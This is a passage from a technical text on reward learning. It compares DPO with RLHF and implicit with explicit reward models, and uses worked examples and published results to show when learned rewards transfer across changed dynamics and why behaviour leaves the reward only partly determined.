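Text generation by a language model is a practical example of a task with very short dynamics. The model is the policy, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics add that token to the end of the text. By the first inequality, the shortest program for the best policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the reward. Any advantage the reward has here must lie in the computation or the learning.

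Developers often train language models on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on these pairs to make the preferred responses more likely relative to the others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict which response people prefer, and then trains the language model to score well on it. Choosing between DPO and RLHF is much like choosing between behavioural cloning and IRL, except that the data are comparisons rather than demonstrations.

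There is no obvious reason why learning a reward first should help, since the reward model learns from the same pairs and can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that it doesn't help under ideal conditions. If the reward models can express exactly the same functions as the policies, and training finds the best fit, both methods arrive at the same policy.

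*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) considers what happens when these conditions fail. DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the available policies include the best one but the available reward models don't include the true reward, and RLHF does at least as well as DPO in the opposite case. Abbeel and Ng's grid resembles the opposite case, since 64 regions were enough for the reward but too few for the policy. The paper also finds that DPO uses limited data less efficiently than RLHF.

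Swamy and colleagues then tested whether training a reward model first helps in practice, using the task of summarising online posts. They used Pythia language models and kept the starting model, preference data and training algorithm the same with and without a reward model. In the version with a reward model, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the results. The version with a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller portions of the data.

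Swamy and colleagues explain the gap with a version of Ng and Russell's original argument. Judging a summary may require a simpler function than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to express complicated ones. In their maze example, learning the reward requires some comparisons in which a route that reaches the exit beats one that doesn't, while learning the policy directly requires data on which way to go from every cell.

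They also tested rival explanations. One was that the extra summaries made training easier, even though they contained no new information about people's preferences, but nearly tripling the number of posts used for this step barely changed the results. Another was that reward models are better at learning from varied data, but the reward model still improved on DPO when all the training summaries came from a single language model.

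If judging is easier than writing, the advantage should disappear when judging becomes as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which are much easier to write. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. Computing ROUGE-L requires the reference summary, and anyone who has it could simply copy it, so judging is about as hard as writing. The advantage disappeared completely. Further training with plain DPO still raised the score slightly, so there was room to improve.

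These correct predictions count in favor of the hypothesis, but both results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave a reward model less to choose between. A reward model that isn't given the reference summary may also be inaccurate on new posts, which would make it of little use even if judging were easier in general.

Swamy and colleagues also have evidence that judging summaries is easy. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. Mathematics seems to be different. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports limited success in training a model with 1.7 billion parameters to grade its own answers, and using the grades as a reward didn't improve the answers. The main experiments used a judge with 32 billion parameters, and the paper concludes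 that improvement depends on the judge being more capable than the model writing the answers.

The phrase "judging is easier than writing" also covers two kinds of gap, which *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates. The computational gap appears in problems such as 3-SAT, where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. The factual gap is the difference between recognising a name in a list and remembering it unprompted. Swamy and colleagues' explanation relies on the computational gap, so a model that recognises good answers only because it has seen the facts before would give it less support.

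### Policies read as reward models

DPO makes another comparison possible, because one can read any language model as a reward model. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a fixed positive number. A response gets a high reward if training has made it more likely. This is an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model uses the same kind of network but gives it a separate output for the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigated why implicit reward models are often worse at ranking responses they haven't seen, even with the same starting model and data.

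Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to judge responses without learning to write good ones, which contradicts one suggested reason, that it has to learn both. An implicit model can score every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one while its probability of writing a correct response rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ is 3 and β is 1, that factor is about 20. A model that originally found a correct answer once in a trillion attempts might now find one 20 times in a trillion, and still rank every correct answer above every incorrect one.

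They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. After training, the implicit model distinguished valid trips from invalid ones with an accuracy of 0.993 on new networks, against 0.980 for the explicit model, but the implicit model failed to write a single valid trip. This task may suit implicit models unusually well. A trip is valid if every pair of consecutive points has a link between them, so a score that adds up token by token can check one link at a time. The quality of a summary probably can't be split into separate checks as easily.

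Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit models depend too much on exact wording. An explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit model adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens. Training it to favour one way of agreeing with a statement raises the probability of the tokens in that wording, which can lower the probability of other ways of agreeing.

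Razin and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training both kinds of model to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models remained perfect, but the accuracy of the implicit models fell to about 0.02. Guessing would have given 0.5, so the implicit models ranked nearly all the paraphrases the wrong way round.

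The results on more realistic data were less one-sided. Razin and colleagues trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either general chat or mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
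| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Explicit rewards did better when the wording changed and the subject stayed the same, but implicit rewards did better by about 10 points when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Representing the reward separately from the policy therefore doesn't always make it generalise better. All these tests changed the prompts and responses but not the dynamics of writing, so they concern a different kind of transfer from the one in the argument for IRL.

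Explicit models also did better on *RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark that tests reward models on varied preferences. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored 55.4 on average as an implicit reward model, and an explicit reward model of the same size from the same Llama family scored 68.0. The two were trained on different data, so the difference may not come from the type of reward model.

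Razin and colleagues' findings weaken one part of Swamy and colleagues' case. Swamy and colleagues also found that reward models which score a response token by token are less accurate on new pairs, and they took this as a sign that such models have to learn something more complicated, close to the policy itself. Dependence on exact wording could instead explain that result. But Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing may still explain why RLHF produces better language models than DPO, and their experiments don't address the results with two-word summaries or ROUGE-L.

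## What carries over when the true reward is known

If the learner is given the true reward instead of having to infer it, the claim that this reward carries over is almost true by definition. The optimal policy in the target environment is whichever policy earns the most true reward there, so a learner that can optimise the true reward in that environment will find it. No other description of the task can lead to a better policy. A copied policy may not be optimal there, because the expert chose it to suit the old dynamics.

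The argument holds only if the reward depends solely on things that mean the same in both environments and the learner can optimise that reward in the new one. Either condition can fail.

### Two routes to a goal

An agent can reach a goal by two routes. The short route takes two steps, but with probability p the second step goes wrong and the run ends with no reward. The safe route takes four steps and always works. The goal pays 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the values are

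short route: 0.9^2 × (1 − p) = 0.81(1 − p)

safe route: 0.9^4 = 0.656

The two routes are equally good when p is 0.19. The short route is better below that value and the safe route is better above it, so an expert who works where p is 0.1 takes the short route.

| Chance of failure, p | Short route | Safe route | Copied policy earns | Replanning earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
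| 0.15 | 0.689 | 0.656 | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| 0.3 | 0.567 | 0.656 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| 0.6 | 0.324 | 0.656 | 0.324 | 0.656 |

When p rises to 0.3, the copied policy earns 0.567 instead of 0.656, a loss of about 14 per cent. Arora and Doshi prefer the reward to the policy partly because there is no straightforward way to revise a policy. The example supports this, since nobody could tell from "take the short route" that the expert's choice would change when p reached 0.19.

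The loss can be larger when the copied policy was only nearly optimal. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) shows that a guarantee of near-optimality can fail when the dynamics change, even if the reward stays the same. A policy can handle some states badly and still score well because it rarely visits them, and new dynamics may lead it to those states often.

People seem to replan in a similar way. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* describes an experiment in which Selinger, Donelan and colleagues fitted people with a motorised knee brace. Its resistance depended on how often the wearer stepped, so the experimenters could raise or lower the stepping rate that used the least energy. The participants adopted the new rate even when it saved them little energy, but only after practice, so wanting to save energy wasn't enough for them to know straight away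 how to walk.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Ng and Russell called the reward "robust" as well as transferable. "Robust" can mean at least three things, including robustness to changed dynamics, which the two routes illustrate.

A known reward can also apply to states nobody has seen, depending on how the designer wrote it. "1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else" covers a corridor built tomorrow, whereas a table of scores for the existing rooms does not. A learner can extend its reward to new states, as Arora and Doshi suggest, but that takes a judgement about the task. For example, 0 is probably the wrong score for a new corridor that runs through an operating theatre.

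The word can also mean robustness to errors in the reward itself. Suppose the learner's reward is wrong by at most e for every state and action. We can bound the damage in three steps:

1. Take any policy. Its values under the true reward and the learner's reward can differ by at most e now, γe one step later, and so on. The total is at most e + γe + γ^2 e + … = e / (1 − γ).
2. The learner chooses the policy that is best by its own reward, so by that reward its choice scores at least as high as the truly optimal policy.
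3. The learner may overrate its own policy by e / (1 − γ) and underrate the optimal one by the same amount. Its true shortfall is therefore at most 2e / (1 − γ).

If e is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, the learner loses at most 0.2. The derivation doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the bound holds in any environment where the learner plans with the correct dynamics. It is a special case of the bound in Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), which also allows for errors in the learner's dynamics.

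The bound often overstates the loss. With p at 0.3, the two routes differ in value by about 0.09. Errors of up to 0.01 can close that gap by at most 0.05, so the learner still takes the safe route and loses nothing. Larger errors are more dangerous. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward past a critical point often lowers true performance. It also derives a rule for stopping before that happens.

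The guarantee requires the reward to be accurate everywhere, not just in the places the expert went. Suppose a locked cupboard is one step from the start. The learner's reward is exact in every other state, but wrongly assigns 1 to entering the cupboard, where the run ends. While the door is locked, the error has no effect. Once someone unlocks it, the learner values the cupboard at 0.9, more than either route is worth, so it walks in and earns nothing. The largest error is now 1, so the bound permits a loss of 20, which guarantees nothing because an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 can never earn more than 10.

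*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that no guarantee is possible if the agent can reach very different states in the two environments, because a learned reward for the new states mostly reflects the learning algorithm's built-in biases. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) notes that a new environment may offer options missing during training, and rewards that led to identical behaviour before may then lead to different behaviour.

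An agent can run into this problem without leaving its environment, since a new policy may visit states that an earlier one avoided. This may partly explain why learned rewards can fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch, as McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

### What replanning costs

A learner with the true reward still has to know or learn the new dynamics, and small mistakes about the dynamics can do more harm than small mistakes about the reward. Suppose the reward is exact, but the learner's model puts half a percentage point of probability on the wrong outcomes at every step, for example by giving a move that works 90 per cent of the time a 90.5 per cent chance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, Lobel and Parr's formula allows a loss of up to 0.86, compared with 0.2 for a reward error of 0.01.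 With a discount factor of 0.99, the corresponding losses are 66 and 2, out of a possible 100. Mistakes about the dynamics compound because a model that predicts the wrong state at one step will usually predict the wrong states afterwards.

These are worst cases, and a learned model can do well in practice. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a planner that used a learned model of the dynamics with five methods that learned policies. They trained all six on recordings of random movements in mazes, then tested whether they could reach given goals in mazes with rearranged walls. Every method received an overhead picture of the new walls, and all could solve a single fixed maze. But only the planner reliably solved the new mazes, even when the training data came from five mazes.

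The planner was also about 100 times slower to run. In a simpler test with two rooms, where the layout never changed and good data were plentiful, it succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 86 to 100 per cent for the other methods. So planning did better only when the layout changed, at least in these simple environments.

Some planning problems, such as Feng and Zhong's task with the logical formula, are out of reach even with perfect knowledge, while others can be solved but take a lot of computation. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs and trained a separate walking policy for each, using the same underlying reward function. This took about five days on 160 graphics processors and more than 2 trillion simulated steps. A learner with the right reward for walking but without those resources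 could still be unable to walk.

### When effort depends on the body

The other condition was that the reward should depend only on things that mean the same in both environments. Being at the goal usually meets this condition, but effort often doesn't, because the same movement is harder for one body than another.

Suppose every step on the two routes also carries an effort penalty of 0.05, and p is 0.3. The safe route is then worth 0.484 and the short one 0.472, so the safe route is still slightly better. If the agent has a heavier body, for which the penalty is 0.1 per step, the safe route's value falls to 0.312 and the short route's to 0.377, so the short route becomes better. A learner that replans for the new body with the old penalty will choose the safe route, even though it has the right dynamics and a reward that was correct for the old body.

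Engineers who build walking robots routinely face the problem that a single formula for torque penalizes some bodies much more than others. In *One Policy to Run Them All*, Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one policy to control 16 robots, from a 200-gram quadruped to a 93-kilogram humanoid. Their reward has two terms for moving at the commanded speed and twelve penalties, including one on the sum of squared joint torques. The weight on that penalty is 20 times larger for two small humanoids than for the heaviest one. Heavier robots need larger torques to do the same thing, and the sum also grows with the number of joints.

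Not all of this tuning reflects a difference in the task. Bohlinger and colleagues explain that unstable robots such as humanoids need low penalties early in training, or they may never learn to balance. They also trained a policy with a single set of weights for all 16 robots, keeping the penalties low. When scored with the individually tuned rewards, it did only slightly worse. So, for these robots, the adjustments mostly affected the details of the gait.

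Designers can also write effort in a form that changes less from body to body. *Shape Your Body* (2026) averages the penalties over a robot's joints or feet, so that an extra leg doesn't automatically increase them. *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the cost of transport, which is the energy a robot uses per unit of distance, divided by its weight. A robot can exploit this measure by walking around obstacles instead of over them. It's also the wrong measure for an owner who pays for the electricity and cares about total energy, because a heavier robot costs more to run. Whoever supplies the reward has to know which kind of effort the task is meant to save.

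### Why old values do not carry over

A value function predicts future rewards, so it depends on the dynamics. In the two-door building, an agent with the old state values did as well as one with the reward because only the first step changed. When the change lies further ahead, the old values can lead to the wrong choice, as in the example with two routes. When p is 0.1, the halfway point of the short route has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the first stop on the safe route has a value of 0.9^3 = 0.729. If p rises to 0.3, the value of the halfway point falls to 0.63. An agent that looks one step ahead with the old values still rates it at 0.81, so it takes the short route and earns 0.567, the same as the copied policy.

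One can separate a value function into a part that depends on the dynamics and a part that doesn't. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the value of a policy as a list of reward weights multiplied by a list of "successor features". These are the expected discounted totals of each feature, and Abbeel and Ng used the same totals. In the two-route example there is one feature, being at the goal. Its weight is 1 whatever p is, and its total for the short route is 0.81(1 − p). When the dynamics change, an agent can keep the weights but has to relearn the totals. The weights are the reward, which is exactly the part worth keeping according to the argument for IRL.

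The old totals may still help as a starting point. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) treats them as noisy measurements of the new totals, and the agent then corrects these estimates with experience.

An agent given the correct reward can still fail when the dynamics change. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn where many different policies lead and can then produce a policy for any reward without more training. When the training data came from several layouts of a four-room grid, the standard method averaged over the layouts and produced policies that suited none of them. It scored 0.15 on new layouts, no better than moving at random. Adding a network that inferred the current dynamics from a short recording of random movement raised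 the score to 0.40, and a further refinement raised it to 0.61. When the researchers labelled each training layout, the agent scored 0.90 on those layouts but 0.10 on new ones. All these agents received the correct reward, so the differences came from how well they handled the dynamics.

### When a copied policy is enough

A copied policy loses no reward as long as the expert's action is still the best one, as it is on the two routes whenever p is below 0.19. Someone who expects only small changes, and knows that the expert's choice was best by a wide margin, can reasonably copy the policy and skip planning.

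Another option is to train one policy across many different dynamics. Roboticists do this with domain randomisation, varying properties such as friction in a simulator so that the policy will also work on a real robot. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove that under mild conditions this can succeed without any real-world training, and show that it is important for the policy to have memory.

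In the example of the two routes, suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, and the agent can't tell which. Without a memory, it has to commit to one route. It should take the safe route, which earns 0.656, because the short one earns 0.648 on average. But when p is 0.1, this choice earns 0.073 less than the short route would. An agent that remembers earlier runs can try the short route, count the failures and settle on the better one. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of systems that no single fixed linear rule can keep stable using only the present state, but that a rule using recent history as well can.

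Even behavioural cloning can produce a policy that transfers widely. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* trained a separate expert for each simulated robot, then cloned the experts into one policy that also receives a description of the robot's body. The policy learned from 817 of the simulated robots and then ran, unchanged, on two real robots that were not among them. The four-legged robot walked well and the humanoid less well. When the experimenters restricted one of the four-legged robot's knees, it walked with a stable limp. The variety of bodies was essential, because with only 5 per cent of them, adding more demonstrations soon stopped helping. But every demonstration came from an expert that had already optimised a reward for its own body, so the cloned policy was copying the results of that optimisation.

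*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs close to optimally across a large enough set of changes to that environment. One can recover this model from the agent's choices. A policy that transfers that widely must therefore contain much of the knowledge of the dynamics that a planner would need.

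## What behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward

The fourth premise of the argument for IRL is that the expert's behaviour reveals the reward. For the fairest test of this premise, suppose the expert behaves exactly as the learner assumes, and the learner knows the dynamics and can watch for as long as it likes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the learner can then find the policy by counting. If the expert keeps returning to every state, the share of visits to a state on which it takes a given action settles at the probability of that action under its policy. Once the learner knows the policy, more data of the same kind can't resolve any remaining doubt about the reward.

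### All the state rewards that fit an optimal policy

Ng and Russell's theorem of 2000 describes every state-only reward for which a given policy is optimal. Number the actions so that the expert's action in every state is action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities for action 1, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state, and let Pₐ be the same table for another action a. The expert's policy is optimal for a list of state rewards R exactly when

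(P₁ − Pₐ) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every row and for every other action a. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the central steps of the proof:

1. The values V of the expert's policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R.
2. The policy is optimal if no other action has a higher action value in any state. The reward R(s) is the same for every action in s, so it cancels, and only the average value of the next state matters.
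3. The expert's action must therefore lead to next states at least as valuable as those of any other action, so P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives the inequality.

In the building with two doors, the expert has a real choice only at the start. The inequality there reduces to the condition that the treasure room's reward is at least as high as the empty room's. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and −5, and the start can have any reward.

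The zero reward also satisfies the inequality for every policy, because it makes the left-hand side 0. Ng and Russell called the existence of so many fitting rewards "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell added two rules of thumb for choosing one reward from this large set. One is to prefer rewards that separate the expert's policy from the alternatives by the largest margin. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, writes the margin as a sum, over all states and all other actions, of how much better the expert's action is. Since doubling the rewards would double the margin, the method needs a limit on their size. The other is to prefer sparse rewards, which are zero in most states, by subtracting a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values from the margin. According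 to The Gradient, raising λ makes the estimated reward simpler, and Ng and Russell acknowledged that other rules might be useful. A standard linear program can find the best reward under both rules.

These rules exclude the zero reward unless λ is too large, but they needn't find the true one. Take the expert who chose between two routes to a goal when the short route failed 10 per cent of the time. The short route passes through a halfway point and the safe route through three stops. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the margin at the start is

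halfway point + 0.081 × goal − first stop − 0.9 × second stop − 0.81 × third stop

where each name stands for the reward in that state. Both routes lead to the goal, so a reward there does little to separate them. With λ at 0.5, the rules give the halfway point a reward of 1, each stop on the safe route −1, and the goal 0, although the goal is the only thing the expert wants.

This reward reproduces the expert's choice with a wide margin. When the short route's failure rate rises to 30 per cent, a learner that replans with this reward still takes the short route and earns 0.567 instead of 0.656. Changing λ doesn't help. When λ is below 0.081, the goal also gets a reward of 1, but the learner still prefers the short route. When λ is above 1, every reward is zero.

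### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward never affect the optimal policy. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a change called potential shaping. A potential Φ gives each state a number, with 0 for states in which a run has ended. Shaping adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every transition from a state s to a next state s′. The theorem is that the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the original in every MDP, whatever the dynamics.

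The reason is that the additions cancel along any run. If the run visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Potential shaping changes the return only by the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that in each state s, shaping lowers every action value by the same amount, Φ(s), and lowers the soft action values that govern a soft-optimal expert by that amount too. Shaping therefore doesn't change the behaviour of a perfect optimiser or a soft-optimal expert, so a learner can't tell from either one's behaviour whether its reward includes shaping.

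This ambiguity would be harmless for transfer if the learner stored the shaping as a score on transitions. The shaping would then cancel whichever transitions the dynamics make likely, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

### The policy as its own reward

A soft-optimal expert's choices reveal more about the reward than a perfect optimiser's do. Cao and colleagues worked out in 2021 how much this helps. They consider rewards on states and actions, and an expert with policy π whose entropy bonus has weight λ, also called the temperature. (This λ has nothing to do with the sparsity penalty.) Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

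R_v(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, where P is the source dynamics. No other rewards do.

To check that such a reward fits, suppose v is the soft value function. The soft action value of a in state s is then R_v(s, a) plus the discounted average of v over the next states. This sum equals λ ln π(a | s) + v(s). A soft-optimal agent chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of this value divided by λ. Since v(s) is the same for every action in s, the agent chooses each action with probability π(a | s), as the expert does. The soft value of s is also v(s), which is consistent with the supposition.

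Cao and colleagues also give an intuitive argument based on counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state, no matter how much behaviour the learner observes. Econometricians had already found much the same ambiguity, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work.

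The simplest choice is v = 0 in every state, which makes the reward λ ln π(a | s), the logarithm of the policy scaled by λ. In the building, the soft-optimal expert takes door A 71 per cent of the time when λ is 1, so the log-policy reward is −0.34 for door A and −1.24 for door B. It is 0 in both rooms, because leaving is the only action there and has probability 1. This reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly even though it no longer includes the treasure.

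As with the action-matching reward, a learner that replans with the log-policy reward gets the old policy back under any dynamics. The soft value of every state is 0 whatever the actions lead to, so only the old probabilities affect the choice. In this case, the reward that IRL recovers is equivalent to a behavioural clone. After someone swaps the doors, the learner still takes door A 71 per cent of the time and earns 0.26 on average, while soft-optimal planning with the true reward would earn 0.64.

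The reward can be even more misleading. If v is 1 for the empty room and 0 everywhere else, the formula gives a reward of 1 for the empty room, 0 for the treasure room, −0.34 for door A and −2.14 for door B. In the original building, the penalty for door B outweighs the reward for the room behind it by just enough to reproduce the observed behaviour. After the swap, the learner takes door A, which now leads to the empty room, 94 per cent of the time.

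Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume a constant v, such as 0, which amounts to assuming that the expert considers only the immediate reward.

### Where the transfer error comes from

The log-policy reward and potential shaping are closely related. The true reward R is one of the rewards in Cao and colleagues' family, the one for which v is the expert's true soft value function, V. Write Φ for the difference V − v. Every other reward that fits is then the true reward plus shaping, averaged over the next states in the source environment:

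R_v(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P_source(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A reward on states and actions has no place for the actual next state, so the learner has to average the shaping using some dynamics. The behaviour it explains came from the source environment, so it uses the source dynamics. In the target environment, harmless shaping would need an average over the target dynamics instead. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

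error(s, a) = γ × [ Σ P_source(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Σ P_target(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) ]

The error is the discount factor times the difference in expected potential between the source and target environments. A learner that uses R_v to replan in the target environment behaves as if it were maximising the true reward plus this error.

The two-door building shows the effect most clearly with an expert who always takes the best door. Let the potential of each state be its optimal value, which is 0.9 at the start, 1 in the treasure room and 0 in the empty room. The shaped reward on states and actions is

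door A: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0

door B: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9

and it is 0 in both rooms. These are also the numbers that the log-policy reward approaches as the temperature falls to zero and the expert stops making mistakes. The table shows the action values at the start before and after the swap.

| Reward used for planning | Original doors: A / B | Doors swapped: A / B | Choice after the swap |
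|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 | B |
| Shaped reward on transitions | 0 / −0.9 | −0.9 / 0 | B |
| Shaped reward on states and actions | 0 / −0.9 | 0 / −0.9 | A |

With the shaping assigned to transitions, the learner loses 0.9 for entering the empty room through either door, so it switches doors when the rooms swap places. With the shaping assigned to actions, it loses 0.9 for taking door B wherever that door leads. The error formula gives an error of +0.9 for door A and −0.9 for door B, which is enough to reverse the correct ranking.

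A smaller change in the dynamics causes a smaller error if the potential stays the same. When door A leads to the treasure room 80 per cent of the time, the error is 0.18 for door A and 0 for door B, and the learner still makes the right choice. But the behaviour puts no limit on the potential. If the potential is −100 in the treasure room and 0 elsewhere, the folded reward is −90 for going through door A and 101 in the treasure room. In the original building, door A is still worth −90 + 0.9 × 101 = 0.9. If door A starts to fail 1 per cent of the time, its value falls to −0.009, and the learner chooses door B, which leads to the empty room.

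With the same reward, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 reduces the value of door A to −0.11, even if the doors' reliability doesn't change. The learner would again choose door B, and defining the shaping on transitions wouldn't prevent this.

Ordinary rewards can be just as hard to tell apart as one with an odd entry penalty, so ruling out implausible rewards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one soft-optimal expert values the goal at the end of the two routes at 1 and loses 0.1 per step, while another values the goal at 3.11 and loses nothing per step. When the short route fails 10 per cent of the time, as in the original environment, both experts take it on about 56 per cent of runs, so a learner that watched only that environment couldn't tell which expert it had seen. When the short route fails 30 per cent of the time, it is still better for the first expert, but the safe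 route is better for the second.

### What each kind of data leaves open

The ambiguity about the reward depends on what the learner observes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues classify it for many kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They count the data as good enough for a given use, such as computing an optimal policy, if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. The following table assumes unlimited data and rewards that can depend on the next state.

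| What the learner observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal action values | How the reward for an action is divided among its possible next states |
| A soft-optimal policy | The same division, and potential shaping |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Total rewards of complete runs | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, and rewards on unreachable transitions |
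| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Only the rewards on impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of runs | At least the scale, and sometimes everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |

Recordings of an expert narrow down the reward slightly less than the expert's full policy does. For example, no recording can contain information about the locked cupboard near the start of the two routes, because nobody could reach it. If the expert is a perfect optimiser, its recordings also allow any reward in places it could have visited but didn't, as long as that reward wouldn't make leaving its path worthwhile.

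The table shows that noisy comparisons, surprisingly, reveal more than error-free ones. In these noisy comparisons, a person makes more mistakes when two runs are closer in value, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference. Error-free comparisons reveal only which run is better. For example, knowing that someone prefers gold to silver and silver to nothing doesn't settle whether they would give up a guaranteed silver for an even chance of gold.

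Most of this ambiguity does no harm when the goal is to find an optimal policy in the same environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* finds that demonstrations from an optimal or soft-optimal expert are sufficient for this, as are total rewards and noisy comparisons. Error-free comparisons are not sufficient, because they show only which outcome is better, and when outcomes are uncertain the best policy may depend on how much better it is.

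The guarantee fails when the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any pair of dynamics, another reward exists that gives every action the same average as the true reward in the source environment, but any chosen average in the target wherever the dynamics differ. For each state and action, the new reward has to satisfy one equation under the source probabilities and another under the target probabilities. These equations never conflict when the two lists of probabilities differ, so a solution always exists.

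*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent tries to move right, it ends up to the right, above right or below right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any movement to the right, diagonal or straight, and −1 for any movement to the left. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed for the left. On the slippery grid, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. If the grid stops being slippery, so that the agent always moves straight in the direction it chooses, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

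The paper also measures the distance between rewards that fit the source behaviour, from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, the maximum. Some pair of these rewards always has a distance of 1 in the target environment, even if its dynamics differ from the source's only slightly and in a single state. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where the agent's actions make a difference.

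These results describe the worst reward that fits the behaviour, but a real algorithm also has a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. If the true reward is simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, it may do much better than the worst case. It may also do badly, as the margin and sparsity rules did on the two routes, and a reward that just encodes the copied policy can itself be simple.

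Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result about arbitrary averages also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, a learner can no longer shift reward from one possible next state to another. They add that some shaping usually remains possible under this restriction, depending on the environment. Cao and colleagues' theorem is more definite, leaving one free number per state in every environment. The two claims are compatible if the learner can shape the reward on transitions and then average over the next states, because the averaged reward depends only on the state and action, even though the shaping by itself might not.

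### Ambiguity that does no harm

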